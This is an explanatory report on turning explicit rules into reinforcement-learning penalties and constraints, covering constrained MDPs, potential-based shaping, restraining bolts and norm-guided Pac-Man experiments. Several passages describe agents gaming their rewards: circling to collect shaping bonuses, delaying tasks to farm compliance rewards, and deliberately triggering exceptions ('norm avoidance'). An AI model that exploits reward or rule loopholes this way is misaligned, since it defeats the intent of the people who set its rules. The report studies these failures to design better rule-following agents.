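# Penalty terms in reinforcement learning as a way to make agents follow explicit rules

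## Rewards, rules and constraints: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The designer defines the reward, and in the basic form of the method, a rule can affect the agent's behaviour only through the reward. Designers therefore usually add a rule to training by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule.

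Penalties of this kind are common in simulated robotics. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) describes a standard task in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk. It earns reward for forward speed and a bonus for staying upright, and it loses reward for energy use and for the force of its feet hitting the floor. The designer usually finds the coefficient for each signal by trial and error.

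Writing a penalty for breaking a rule takes one line of code, but getting an agent to follow the rule because of it is harder. Some researchers prefer to leave the reward unchanged and state the rule as a constraint, which limits how much the agent may break it.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in a state s, such as a robot's position on a map, and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each available action in each state. Under many policies, the agent always takes the same action in a given state. A policy under which it chooses by chance is a randomised policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

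The return is the sum of the rewards an agent receives. Most work discounts it by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, train a navigation agent with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, so a reward at the limit keeps about 4 per cent of its value. Setting γ = 1 removes discounting, which is harmless as long as every episode ends. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes.

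Suppose a delivery robot has a parcel for a house on the far side of a lawn. It receives a reward of 20 for delivering the parcel and −1 for each step, with no discounting. Crossing the lawn is forbidden, but it takes only 5 steps, so that route has a return of 15. The path around the lawn takes 11 steps and has a return of 9. The robot can also refuse the job, for a return of 0.

These rewards are the same whether or not the lawn is forbidden, so a perfectly trained robot will walk straight across the grass. A better learning algorithm will only make it do so more reliably.

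### From a rule to a penalty

A norm, or rule, is an explicit statement of what an agent must, must not or may do, such as "The robot must not cross the lawn." Before training starts, the designer has to decide whether any gain in the task would be large enough to justify a crossing, because the rule leaves this open.

A rule is hard if no amount of task success can make up for a violation. A rule is soft if enough task success can, and it then needs a stated exchange rate between the two. For example, the owner of a lawn might dislike footprints but accept a fixed fee for each crossing. A robot that crosses when the time saved is worth more than the fee has then done what the owner wanted. Under a hard rule, the same behaviour is a failure.

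Training needs a number where the rule has words. The violation signal, or cost, c(s,a) records whether the agent breaks the rule at a given step, or how badly. For the robot, let c be 1 on the step that enters the lawn and 0 on every other step, so that a crossing counts as one violation. Training with a penalty then replaces the task reward with the penalised reward, which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor write as

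r(s,a) − λc(s,a).

The fixed weight λ is the penalty coefficient. The task return is the total reward from the task, excluding penalties. The expected cost is the average total of the violation signal over an episode under a given policy. Because the penalised reward is the task reward minus λ times the violation signal, its expected total is the expected task return minus λ times the expected cost. With discounting, both totals use the same γ.

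λ is measured in task reward per violation, so it sets how much task reward the agent must gain to make a violation worthwhile. This suits a soft rule, which already allows such a trade-off at a given rate. For a hard rule, the designer has to hope that some value of λ is high enough to keep the agent from ever breaking it, and whether one exists depends on the task.

With several rules there are several prices. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set up a game-like arena in which an agent has to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, keeping off forbidden terrain (lava) 99 per cent of the time, and avoiding an empty energy supply 99 per cent of the time. The penalised version of the task has the reward

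R(s,a) − w₁·1[not looking] − w₂·1[in lava] − w₃·1[no energy],

where each bracketed term equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The percentages, which are what the designer actually wanted, appear nowhere in this formula. The designer has to find three weights that happen to produce them.

### The constrained problem

The alternative puts the limit into the problem directly. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a threshold for each. In the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, with J(π) for the expected task return of a policy and J_C(π) for its expected cost, the task is to

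maximise J(π) over all policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the constraint threshold. A policy that meets every constraint is feasible, and the agent must find the best feasible policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes this more plainly as a problem with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies can do. An ordinary MDP is the special case with no restricting functions. The post's examples include a government that must slow the spread of a virus while keeping the economy going, and software for a car that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the classic treatment of the mathematics.

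A penalty coefficient sets how much reward the agent loses for each violation, and the number of violations then depends on training. A threshold instead sets how many violations are permitted, which is more natural to specify when a designer knows how many are tolerable but not how much task reward each is worth. Several algorithms search during training for the penalty coefficient that matches the threshold, and call it a Lagrange multiplier.

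This is an advantage only if the person choosing d understands what its values mean, which is not the case for many costs, such as a physical quantity on an open scale. Roy and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and others (2020) in which the researchers had to train an agent without constraints to learn the typical range of costs before they could choose thresholds.

A cost that takes only the values 0 and 1 removes the difficulty. Let Z be the total weight of the steps in an episode, 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T. Roy and colleagues show that the expected cost equals Z times the probability that a step breaks the rule. Discounting gives earlier steps more weight in that probability. Dividing the threshold by Z gives the largest share of steps on which the agent may break the rule. If the agent must stay off the lava 99 per cent of the time, this share is 0.01. If it must look at the marker 90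 per cent of the time, the cost is 1 on each step when it looks elsewhere, and the share is 0.1. In their experiments, they average the cost over a batch of steps, so early and late steps count equally.

That is a frequency per step. When a violation can happen at most once in an episode, the undiscounted threshold is a frequency per episode, which is often what people have in mind. For example, Tessler and colleagues train a simulated Mars rover with crash limits of 0.01 and 0.5. Crashing into a rock ends the rover's episode, so these are limits on the probability that a trip fails. Likewise, the robot's c is 1 only when it enters the lawn, which happens at most once per delivery, so d is the largest share of deliveries that may go over the grass. If c were 1 on every step spent on the lawn, d would limit the average number of lawn steps per delivery, and the same value of d would allow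 fewer crossings.

Setting d to zero comes closest to a hard rule, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. With d = 0, the lawn route is no longer feasible for the robot. The best remaining option is the path, which scores 9, compared with 0 for refusing the job.

If d is above zero, the constraint limits an average, so a single delivery may still cross the lawn while the policy stays within its limit. Papers do not always make this distinction. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "hard safe constraint" for any limit on expected cost, which is a weaker requirement than a hard rule in the sense used here.

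### Potential-based shaping

Some penalties for stepping on the lawn do not change the best policy, however large they are. This follows from a result about reward shaping, a technique first developed to solve a different problem. An agent that receives reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before it finds any, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. The agent may then collect these smaller rewards without completing the task. The standard example is a bicycle-riding agent that learns to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting its bonus for progress.

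Khabibullaev and Dandekar deliberately caused this failure in a small grid world. They gave the agent a bonus for each step towards the goal but no penalty for stepping away from it. By their calculation, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells earns a discounted total of about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 training runs with this bonus.

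In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified the added rewards that are free of this danger. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that the altered problem has exactly the same best policies as the original, whatever numbers the designer chose for Φ. They also proved a converse. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, it means that no other form of bonus is safe in every possible environment. A particular bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment.

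The proof of the main claim is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T that the agent might pass through, and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The opening bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the next one, once multiplied out, contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and with every later state: its potential comes in with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign, at the same discount, when the agent leaves. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends are left:

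γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. In tasks that never end, the remaining term γ^T Φ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

The condition on the final state matters because an agent that could finish in states with different potentials would have a reason to prefer one ending to another, and the best policy might change. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) drops the condition despite this risk, to get a stronger effect on the speed of learning.

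In the robot example, suppose Φ is −6 everywhere on the lawn and 0 everywhere else, including the house. With no discounting, stepping onto the lawn adds −6 − 0 = −6 to the reward, moving from one patch of grass to another adds nothing, and stepping off adds 0 − (−6) = +6. If the first of the five steps enters the lawn and the last one leaves it for the front door, the robot's rewards are −7, −1, −1, −1 and +25, which sum to 15, as before. The path still returns 9 and refusal still returns 0. The best policy is unchanged because the robot regains on leaving the lawn the 6 it lost on entering. The same would be true of a penalty of 6,000 if leaving the lawn added 6,000 back.

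The fine still cancels out when rewards are discounted. Discounting makes the later refund worth less than the earlier charge, but the formula makes up the difference exactly by adding a small positive reward, 6(1 − γ), for each step from one patch of grass to the next.

Shaping does change the course of learning. Bahrpeyma reports a result by Wiewiora (2003) for simple learners that keep a table with one value for each action in each state. For these learners, adding a shaping reward has the same effect on learning as starting the table with the potentials as its values. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, but it does not make the agent careful while it learns, as the grid-world experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar show. In one of their tasks, a line of lava with a single gap blocks the route, and stepping into lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the distance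 to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, but lava must have potential zero because it is an end state. The agent therefore gets a bonus for stepping into lava. Halfway along the route, this bonus is about +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total whether or not the agent dies, so dying is never the best policy. Early in training, however, a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths.

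If the penalty λ is above zero, a robot that steps onto the lawn and straight back to where it started loses λ and recovers none of it. Under potential-based shaping without discounting, the added rewards around any such loop must sum to zero, a condition that lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use to introduce the theorem. So no potential Φ can reproduce the penalty.

If every best policy for the task breaks the rule, as with the robot, a designer should not want a penalty that leaves the set of best policies unchanged, because the rule-breaking policies would remain best. To stop them, the penalty has to remove them from that set, and Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem shows that shaping cannot do this. A penalty that isn't shaping can still fail, since a very small λ would also leave the robot on the grass. A penalty that works must give up the theorem's guarantee, so no theorem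 ensures that the new best policy is one the designer wants. The robot might take the path, or it might do something the designer would like even less than crossing the lawn.

Much of the literature uses "reward shaping" for both. Tessler and colleagues apply the term to any penalty whose coefficient stays fixed during training, and *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) describes shaping as adding a weighted penalty term. Neither is shaping in the strict sense of the 1999 theorem. A quick test for shaping in that sense is whether later rewards cancel the penalty.

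## Turning a written rule into a violation signal

The lawn rule is easy to turn into a number because a program can check it one step at a time. The program needs a list of what is true at each step, such as "on the lawn" or "carrying a parcel", and a test on that list. Researchers call these items labels and the function that supplies them a labelling function. The test for the lawn rule is whether the robot moves from outside the area labelled "lawn" to inside it during that step.

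The methods below all assume that the labels are given and correct. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) concede that this would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggest that a program that detects objects in images could supply the labels. Any error in the labels causes an error in the violation signal. If the robot's map draws the lawn too small, the robot can drive over the missing strip of grass without being penalized.

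A cost of 0 or 1 treats all violations alike. If the owner minds some more than others, the designer can give those a higher cost, for example 1 for entering the lawn and 3 for entering a flower bed. These numbers make three trips over the grass exactly as bad as one through the flowers, a ratio that few written rules specify. They also change the meaning of the constraint threshold, so that d = 0.03 allows either 3 per cent of deliveries over the lawn or 1 per cent through the flower bed.

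A program can also compute the grade from arguments. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), describes AJAR, an earlier system that does this. In AJAR, a small program called a judge assesses the agent's conduct against one moral value, such as environmental sustainability. It stores arguments for and against the conduct and records which arguments defeat others. After each step, it sets aside the arguments that do not apply and those that others defeat. The grade can be the share of the remaining arguments that favour the agent, so one in favour and three against give 0.25. Alcaraz accepts such grades in ethics, where people make compromises, but objects to them for binding rules, because the agent can balance the grades against success in its task.

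Alcaraz also considers using the violation signal to multiply the reward by zero whenever the agent breaks a rule. One problem is that the robot's reward for an ordinary step is −1, so replacing it with zero would make a step onto the grass better than a step on the path. Another is that two violations at once would have the same effect as one.

### Rules about the order of events

Many rules cannot be checked one step at a time. Suppose a robot that has driven through mud must not enter a house until it has crossed a cleaning mat. Two robots at the same door are about to take the same step, but only one has muddy wheels. If the state records only position, both robots have the same state s and action a, so no function c(s,a) can be 1 for one robot and 0 for the other.

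A designer could spot the problem and add a "muddy" variable by hand. For longer rules it is hard to see what the agent needs to remember, and temporal logic offers a systematic way to work it out. Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬). Two of them are ◇, "at some point", and U, "until". A variant called LTLf covers sequences that end, as episodes do. In this language, the robot breaks the rule if

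◇(mud ∧ (¬mat U house)),

which means that at some point it is in mud, and from then on it stays off the mat until it is in a house. The same pattern covers any rule of the form "after A, never B until C".

A known procedure turns every LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads the labels. The mud rule needs three:

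| Automaton's state | reads "mud" | reads "mat" | reads "house" | reads anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | muddy | clean | clean | clean |
| muddy | muddy | clean | violated | muddy |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The cost is 1 on the step that takes the automaton into "violated". The designer then adds the automaton's state q to the agent's own state s, so the agent learns what to do for each pair (s, q). The two robots at the door are now in different states, and an ordinary learning algorithm can treat them differently. However, this makes the learning problem larger. A robot with 100 possible positions now has up to 300 states, and ten rules of this size could multiply the number of positions by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

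In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) use this construction when the rule's writer and the agent describe the world in different terms. The name comes from the *Star Wars* films, where a restraining bolt is a device fitted to a droid to limit what it does. Their bolt is a separate program with its own sensors. It runs the automaton, reports the automaton's state to the agent after each step, and gives the agent an extra reward when the formula is satisfied. The agent never receives the features used in the formula.

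In one simulation, a robot serves at a cocktail party. It knows where the drinks, snacks and guests are, but it cannot identify individual guests or remember who has received what, so without the bolt it would just learn to bring one item to any person by the shortest route. The bolt requires exactly one drink and one snack for each guest, and no alcohol for minors. With two guests, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute of simulation. In the video game Breakout, the researchers gave two agents with different abilities the same bolt, which required them to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. Both learned to follow it. The agent that could only move its paddle had an hour to train, and the one that could also shoot had five minutes.

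The paper's central theorem is that ordinary reinforcement learning on the pairs (s, q) finds the best policy for the task and the bolt together. The proof assumes that, once s and q are known, the features behind the formula do not help predict what happens next, but this is not always true. If the guests swapped seats between parties, for example, the automaton would be in the same state whether the robot was about to serve an adult or a minor, and the robot could not know which drink to bring. In the simulation, the guests sat in fixed places. De Giacomo and colleagues also do not guarantee that the agent will satisfy the formula, even after training, since a designer can write one that no agent in that environment could satisfy.

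Rewarding compliance has its own drawback, because a conditional rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition does not arise. An agent can therefore collect the reward without doing anything to comply. Suppose the delivery robot earned +2 for every step on which it kept the mud rule, with a limit of 100 steps. Each step would then be worth −1 + 2 = +1. Taking the path at once would return 20 − 11 + 22 = 31, while driving around on clean ground and delivering on the last step would return 20 − 100 + 200 = 120.

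For this reason, *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses normative restraining bolts, which describe violations, as the formula above does, and punish them instead of rewarding compliance. An agent that follows the rule receives no extra reward, so it has no reason to delay.

In the table, the automaton never leaves "violated", so a robot that has once carried mud into a house could do it again without further penalty. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), resets the automaton after each violation. For a rule that stays in force for a while, such as the mud rule, the automaton returns to its state before the violation, here "muddy". The robot then receives another penalty for every further step it spends in the house with dirty wheels.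 For a rule about a single act or a deadline, the automaton returns to the start. According to the paper, the translation can in theory produce enormous automata, but many norms, perhaps most, need few temporal operators and give small ones.

### Exceptions and definitions

Some rules are hard to check even though they don't depend on history, because they have exceptions and use terms that need defining. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe to do so. The prohibition and the permission are regulative norms, which govern what an agent does. A program cannot apply them without constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. In this example, turning right counts as proceeding, which makes the permission an exception to the prohibition, and moving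 within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

Classical logic handles a prohibition and a permission for the same act poorly because they contradict each other. Defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for duties and permissions, lets one statement defeat another. Its strict rules have no exceptions and suit definitions, such as that turning right always counts as proceeding. Its defeasible rules give a conclusion unless something counts against it, which suits the prohibition. Its defeaters can only block another rule's conclusion, not establish one, which suits the permission. If two defeasible rules conflict, the designer can state which has priority.

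When a car is at a red light with nothing near it, the prohibition on proceeding would normally cover a right turn, but the permission to turn right when it is safe creates an exception, so the turn incurs no penalty. If a cyclist is half a metre from the car's path, the turn counts as unsafe and the exception no longer applies, so turning right violates the prohibition. Driving straight on breaks the rule in both cases.

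Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning uses a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, to decide when to punish a learning agent. At each step of training, another program translates the labels of the current state and all the norms into defeasible deontic logic. If the prover can derive a prohibition on the action the agent has chosen, the agent receives a fixed punishment. In this report's notation, c(s,a) = 1 exactly when the prohibition follows from the norms and the labels. The designer no longer has to list the violations, which may be impossible for a large body of rules, and the prover's running time grows linearly with the size of the problem. But the method works from the current state alone, so for the mud rule the designer would still have to include the automaton's state among the labels.

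The prover also needs a single agreed set of norms. Alcaraz's thesis proposes a system, π-NoCCHIO, for cases where several parties disagree about the exceptions. A program represents each party and stores its arguments. In one example, the norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's program contains an exception for taxis, which lapses when the taxi is not in service. In the police's program, the exception also lapses on a high-speed road or when there is a parking spot nearby.

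To decide whether a norm is in force, the system accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats. Suppose a taxi in service stops on an ordinary road with nowhere to park. Nothing attacks the exception, so it defeats the norm and the taxi receives no penalty. If there is a parking spot nearby, the police's argument defeats the exception, the norm is back in force, and the taxi has committed a violation. When two arguments attack each other, the system uses a ranking of the parties to decide between them. If the norm's status is still unresolved, the system treats it as not in force, which favours the agent. An agent may also learn to trigger an exception on purpose, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance.

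### Punishing forbidden actions and filtering them out

A theorem prover can also control an agent without punishing it. In the normative supervisor, an earlier system by Neufeld and others, the prover checks every available action before the agent moves, and the supervisor removes the forbidden ones. The agent then picks the best remaining action. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor leaves only the least bad.

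Neufeld compared the two uses in the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man eats pellets in a maze while ghosts hunt him. A power pellet temporarily lets him eat the ghosts. Researchers had already tested rule-following agents on a "vegan" version, in which a rule forbids eating ghosts. Neufeld derived the same prohibition from more abstract norms. Pac-Man must be benevolent at all times, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

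The maze was a grid of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost. An agent gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for being eaten, and lost 1 for each step. Eating the ghost earned 200 points, so an agent that followed the rule against it gave up a sizable reward. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Trained with punishments | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
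|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Punishing the agent cut the number of ghosts it ate to a sixth, and its score hardly fell because it won more often. It still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Almost all of these violations were avoidable, since the same agent with the filter switched on ate one ghost in 1,000 games (by accident, when it ran into the ghost at the moment it ate the power pellet). Although the punishments were correct throughout, 9,000 games of training had not produced the policy with the fewest violations.

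The filter alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play. Neufeld explains this with the example of a vehicle that reaches a private road before finding out that it may not enter, and has to turn back. A delivery robot trained without the lawn rule would do even worse. It learned the value of each position assuming it could cross the grass, so when the filter stops it at the edge, it still rates positions along the edge above the path. Training with punishments lets the agent plan around the rule from the start, and the filter catches the mistakes that remain after training.

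Neufeld then added a norm that explicitly permits eating the blue ghost. After training with this norm, the agent behaved exactly like one with no rule, again eating 0.851 ghosts per game. The prover no longer triggered the punishment, and the learning program had not changed.

This worked less smoothly in a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost. There were too many states for a table, so the agent estimated the value of its actions from a few features of the game. One feature was the number of ghosts of either colour within one step. When Neufeld permitted eating only the blue ghost, the agent still avoided both. The violation signal was correct, but the agent could not learn from it because its features did not distinguish the permitted ghost from the forbidden one. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

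### Conflicts, and duties that follow a violation

When two norms conflict and one has priority, the prover derives only the conclusion of the higher-priority norm, and an agent that acts on it receives no penalty. This is right in Neufeld's example of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. It is less clearly right when the agent caused the conflict. A robot that has promised the same delivery slot to two customers will break one promise whatever it does, and if it isn't penalized for that, it has no reason to stop making double promises.

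Norms that apply only after another norm has been broken are harder to turn into a violation signal. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose a robot must wait at a kerb, and if it fails to wait, it must at least sound its horn. It can wait, drive on with the horn, or drive on silently. Neufeld's theory contains a strict rule that the agent takes only one action at a time, so the duty to wait implies a prohibition on both other actions. Strict conclusions override defeasible ones, so this prohibition overrides the duty to sound the horn, which is defeasible. The robot therefore receives the same punishment for driving on whether or not it sounds the horn.

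Normative restraining bolts avoid this by keeping a separate formula and a separate penalty for each norm. A robot that drives on breaks one norm if it sounds the horn and two if it doesn't, so sounding the horn reduces its total penalty. But someone has to decide how large each penalty should be relative to the others.

Neufeld reports that Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) also translate rules into automata, and that they resolve conflicts between rules by giving each one a weight. Suppose crossing the lawn has a weight of 10 and sounding the horn at night has a weight of 1. A robot that must do one or the other will sound the horn up to nine times to avoid one crossing, but will cross the lawn if it would otherwise have to sound the horn eleven times. Their method needs a model of the environment, and it doesn't cover permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations.

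The alternative is a strict ranking, in which no number of horn blasts could justify a crossing. Researchers call this ranking lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The ranking can also place all the norms above the task. The agent then learns the expected violations and the expected task return for each action in each state. It picks the action with the highest expected task return among those with the fewest expected violations. In the thresholded version, the designer sets a tolerance, and all actions within it count as equally good on violations.

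The tolerance matters whenever there is any risk of a violation. Suppose the path around the lawn has a slippery bend where the robot slides onto the grass on 2 per cent of its trips. The expected number of violations is 1 for crossing the lawn, 0.02 for taking the path and 0 for refusing the job. With no tolerance, the robot refuses every job. With a tolerance of 0.05, the path and refusal count as equal on violations, so the robot takes the path because its task return is higher.

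### Whether the size of the punishment matters

Neufeld claims that norm-guided learning is effective whatever the size of the punishment. The proof is that if the punishment for each violation is 7 instead of 1, every policy's expected total punishment is 7 times as large, so the same policies still have the lowest total.

This claim is correct for policies compared by their punishments alone. It therefore holds for an agent that uses the strict ranking with no tolerance, since that agent considers the task return only to break ties.

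Neufeld also trained agents by linear scalarisation, which multiplies the punishments by a weight w and then adds the two values together. The size of the punishment matters in this method. With w = 1 and a punishment of 1, the delivery robot's score for crossing the lawn is 15 − 1 = 14, which is higher than the path's score of 9. With a punishment of 7, the lawn's score falls to 8, and the path scores higher. Neufeld relies on a result by Rodriguez-Soto and others that some value of w is large enough whenever a policy exists that minimises violations from every state. But the weight and the punishment affect the agent's choice only through their product, which is equivalent to the penalty coefficient λ, and the designer still has to find out how large it must be.

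The claim also fails for a ranking with a tolerance, because the program measures the tolerance in units of punishment. A tolerance of 0.05 permits a 5 per cent chance of one violation if the punishment is 1, but only 0.5 per cent if the punishment is 10.

The size of the penalty stops mattering only when the ranking is completely strict, and strict rankings work badly under risk. In the larger maze, Neufeld's agent with a strict ranking kept Pac-Man where he started, because he could not possibly eat a ghost there. Neufeld and colleagues also describe a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage if the chance of a collision is zero there and above zero on the road.

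Alcaraz nevertheless advises against treating violations as a penalty. If the task reward has no upper limit, the agent may find a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the norm. This is a good objection where rewards are unbounded, but it does not apply to a task like the robot's, where no delivery can return more than 15. π-NoCCHIO keeps violations and rewards separate and uses a thresholded ranking to choose between actions. Alcaraz recommends leaving violations undiscounted in tasks that end, so that a distant but inevitable violation counts in full.

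### Finding weights that produce a ranking

A weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking if the weights are right, and Neufeld and colleagues (2025) compute those weights in advance. They treat the task and each norm as separate objectives, which is called multi-objective reinforcement learning. Their algorithm first collects every policy that would be best under some choice of weights. It then picks the one that is best under the ranking and solves for the smallest weights that make this policy score higher than all the others. They call the result an ordered normative restraining bolt and prove that every optimal policy under these weights respects the ranking.

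They tested it on a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market across the map. The highest-ranked norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the next was to stay out of areas where bandits attack. The only way to the market led through one such area. Given only the norm about dangerous areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. Given both norms, it went through the area it could not avoid but stayed out of another on a route with more resources.

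The computed weights were 15.5 for reaching the market in time and 57.5 for staying out of danger, so the less important norm had the larger weight. This makes sense if a weight measures the penalty needed to outweigh the task reward for breaking a norm. Selling at the market is profitable anyway, so the merchant presumably needed little extra incentive to go there, whereas the route through the bandits' territory offered a large reward. A designer who set the weights by importance would have wrongly given the larger one to reaching the market.

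Another test involved a contrary-to-duty obligation that requires a merchant to give up its goods if it enters a dangerous area and is attacked. The weights were 2.9 for staying out and 67.7 for giving up the goods. The merchant gave up its goods in the dangerous area it had to cross and avoided the other dangerous area.

Separate objectives also make it easier to change the rules later. The program learns a value for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, though some of the remaining weights may then need recalculating. In a third test, a ban on cutting wood had a weight of 88.1. After 15 steps, a permission to cut wood when carrying no wood came into force, with an equal weight in the opposite direction. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second after the permission had begun, and cut no more.

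The method's weakness is how much computation it needs. Finding the two weights for the market and the bandits took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even though the map was small enough to store in a table.

In their 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table, Neufeld and colleagues therefore gave up the exact calculation. They trained agents with weights between 50 and 5,000 and scored the results, running 100 trials for each set of norms with five agents per trial. Training an agent for 20 million steps takes around five hours on one processor core, so the search takes about 2,500 core-hours for each of the most demanding sets.

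Their scoring formula softens the ranking so that the car doesn't just stay in the garage. It adds the agent's game score, as a fraction of the maximum, to a weighted compliance score for each norm. The compliance score is 1 when there are no violations, and its weight is b for lower-ranked norms and b² for higher-ranked ones. With b = 10, the weights are 1 for the game, 10 for a lower norm and 100 for a higher one. A large improvement on a lower norm can then make up for a slight decline on a higher one. As b grows, the formula approaches a strict ranking.

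The experiments used a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 cells with two ghosts. They tested two standard algorithms, DQN, which learns the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Without rules, both ate more than 3.6 ghosts per game. Under the vegan rule, which forbids eating ghosts, DQN ate 0.009 per game and PPO ate 0.005. DQN's average score fell from 1,490 to 869, but its win rate rose from 84 to 93 per cent.

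The researchers then added a higher-ranked norm that contradicts the vegan rule, requiring Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100. An agent that respects this ranking should eat exactly one ghost per game, early on. PPO came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts per game and breaking the higher norm in 3.6 per cent of games. With the same norms and weights, DQN broke the higher norm in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent. The search had chosen the weights for PPO, so the comparison favours PPO.

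They also examined the choice of b, using norms that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early and allowed him to eat only blue ones. Raising b improved compliance with the higher norm only slightly, and it led Pac-Man to eat many more orange ghosts.

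## How large a penalty must be, and when no size works

The delivery robot gets a task return of 15 by crossing the lawn and 9 by taking the path, so the penalty P for each violation must be larger than 6 to keep it off the lawn. Every value above 6 works equally well, because a robot on the path never incurs the penalty.

This changes if the robot can break the rule by accident. Suppose again that the path has a slippery bend, where the robot now slides onto the grass with probability q. A slide takes no extra time but counts as one violation. The expected scores are 15 − P for crossing, 9 − qP for the path and 0 for refusing the job. The path beats crossing when P is above 6/(1 − q) and beats refusal when P is below 9/q.

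| Chance of a slide (q) | P must be above | P must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | no limit |
| 0.02 | 6.12 | 450 |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.6 or more | no value works | no value works |

If P is below this window, the robot crosses the lawn and takes the penalty, and if P is above it, the robot stays at home. The window closes at q = 0.6 because a mixture of crossing and refusing does at least as well as the path. At q = 0.7, a robot that crossed on 70 per cent of its jobs and refused the rest would break the rule as often as one that always took the path, but would earn 10.5 per job instead of 9. The mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores for crossing and refusing, so at least one of those two beats the path whatever P is.

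Whether refusal is a failure depends on the rule. If the rule allows no exceptions and a slide counts as breaking it, refusal is the only acceptable policy, and any large enough penalty produces it. The window matters to an owner who accepts a few slides but no deliberate crossings. The violation signal is 1 for both, so the penalty cannot distinguish them. A designer with better sensors could penalize only deliberate crossings, which would remove the upper limit, but the robot would then have no incentive to take the bend carefully.

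In this small task, P = 15 works whenever any value does, because it makes crossing worth exactly as much as refusing. But to choose it, the designer must know the return of the best route that breaks the rule, and in most tasks nobody knows this before training. Several researchers have therefore looked for penalties that are large enough in general.

### When the agent can always avoid a violation

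Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a large enough penalty exists for tasks in which every action has a certain outcome. The designer lists the failure states, and a run ends when the agent reaches one. Some other states make failure inevitable, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. The remaining states, from which the agent can avoid failure forever, form the viability kernel.

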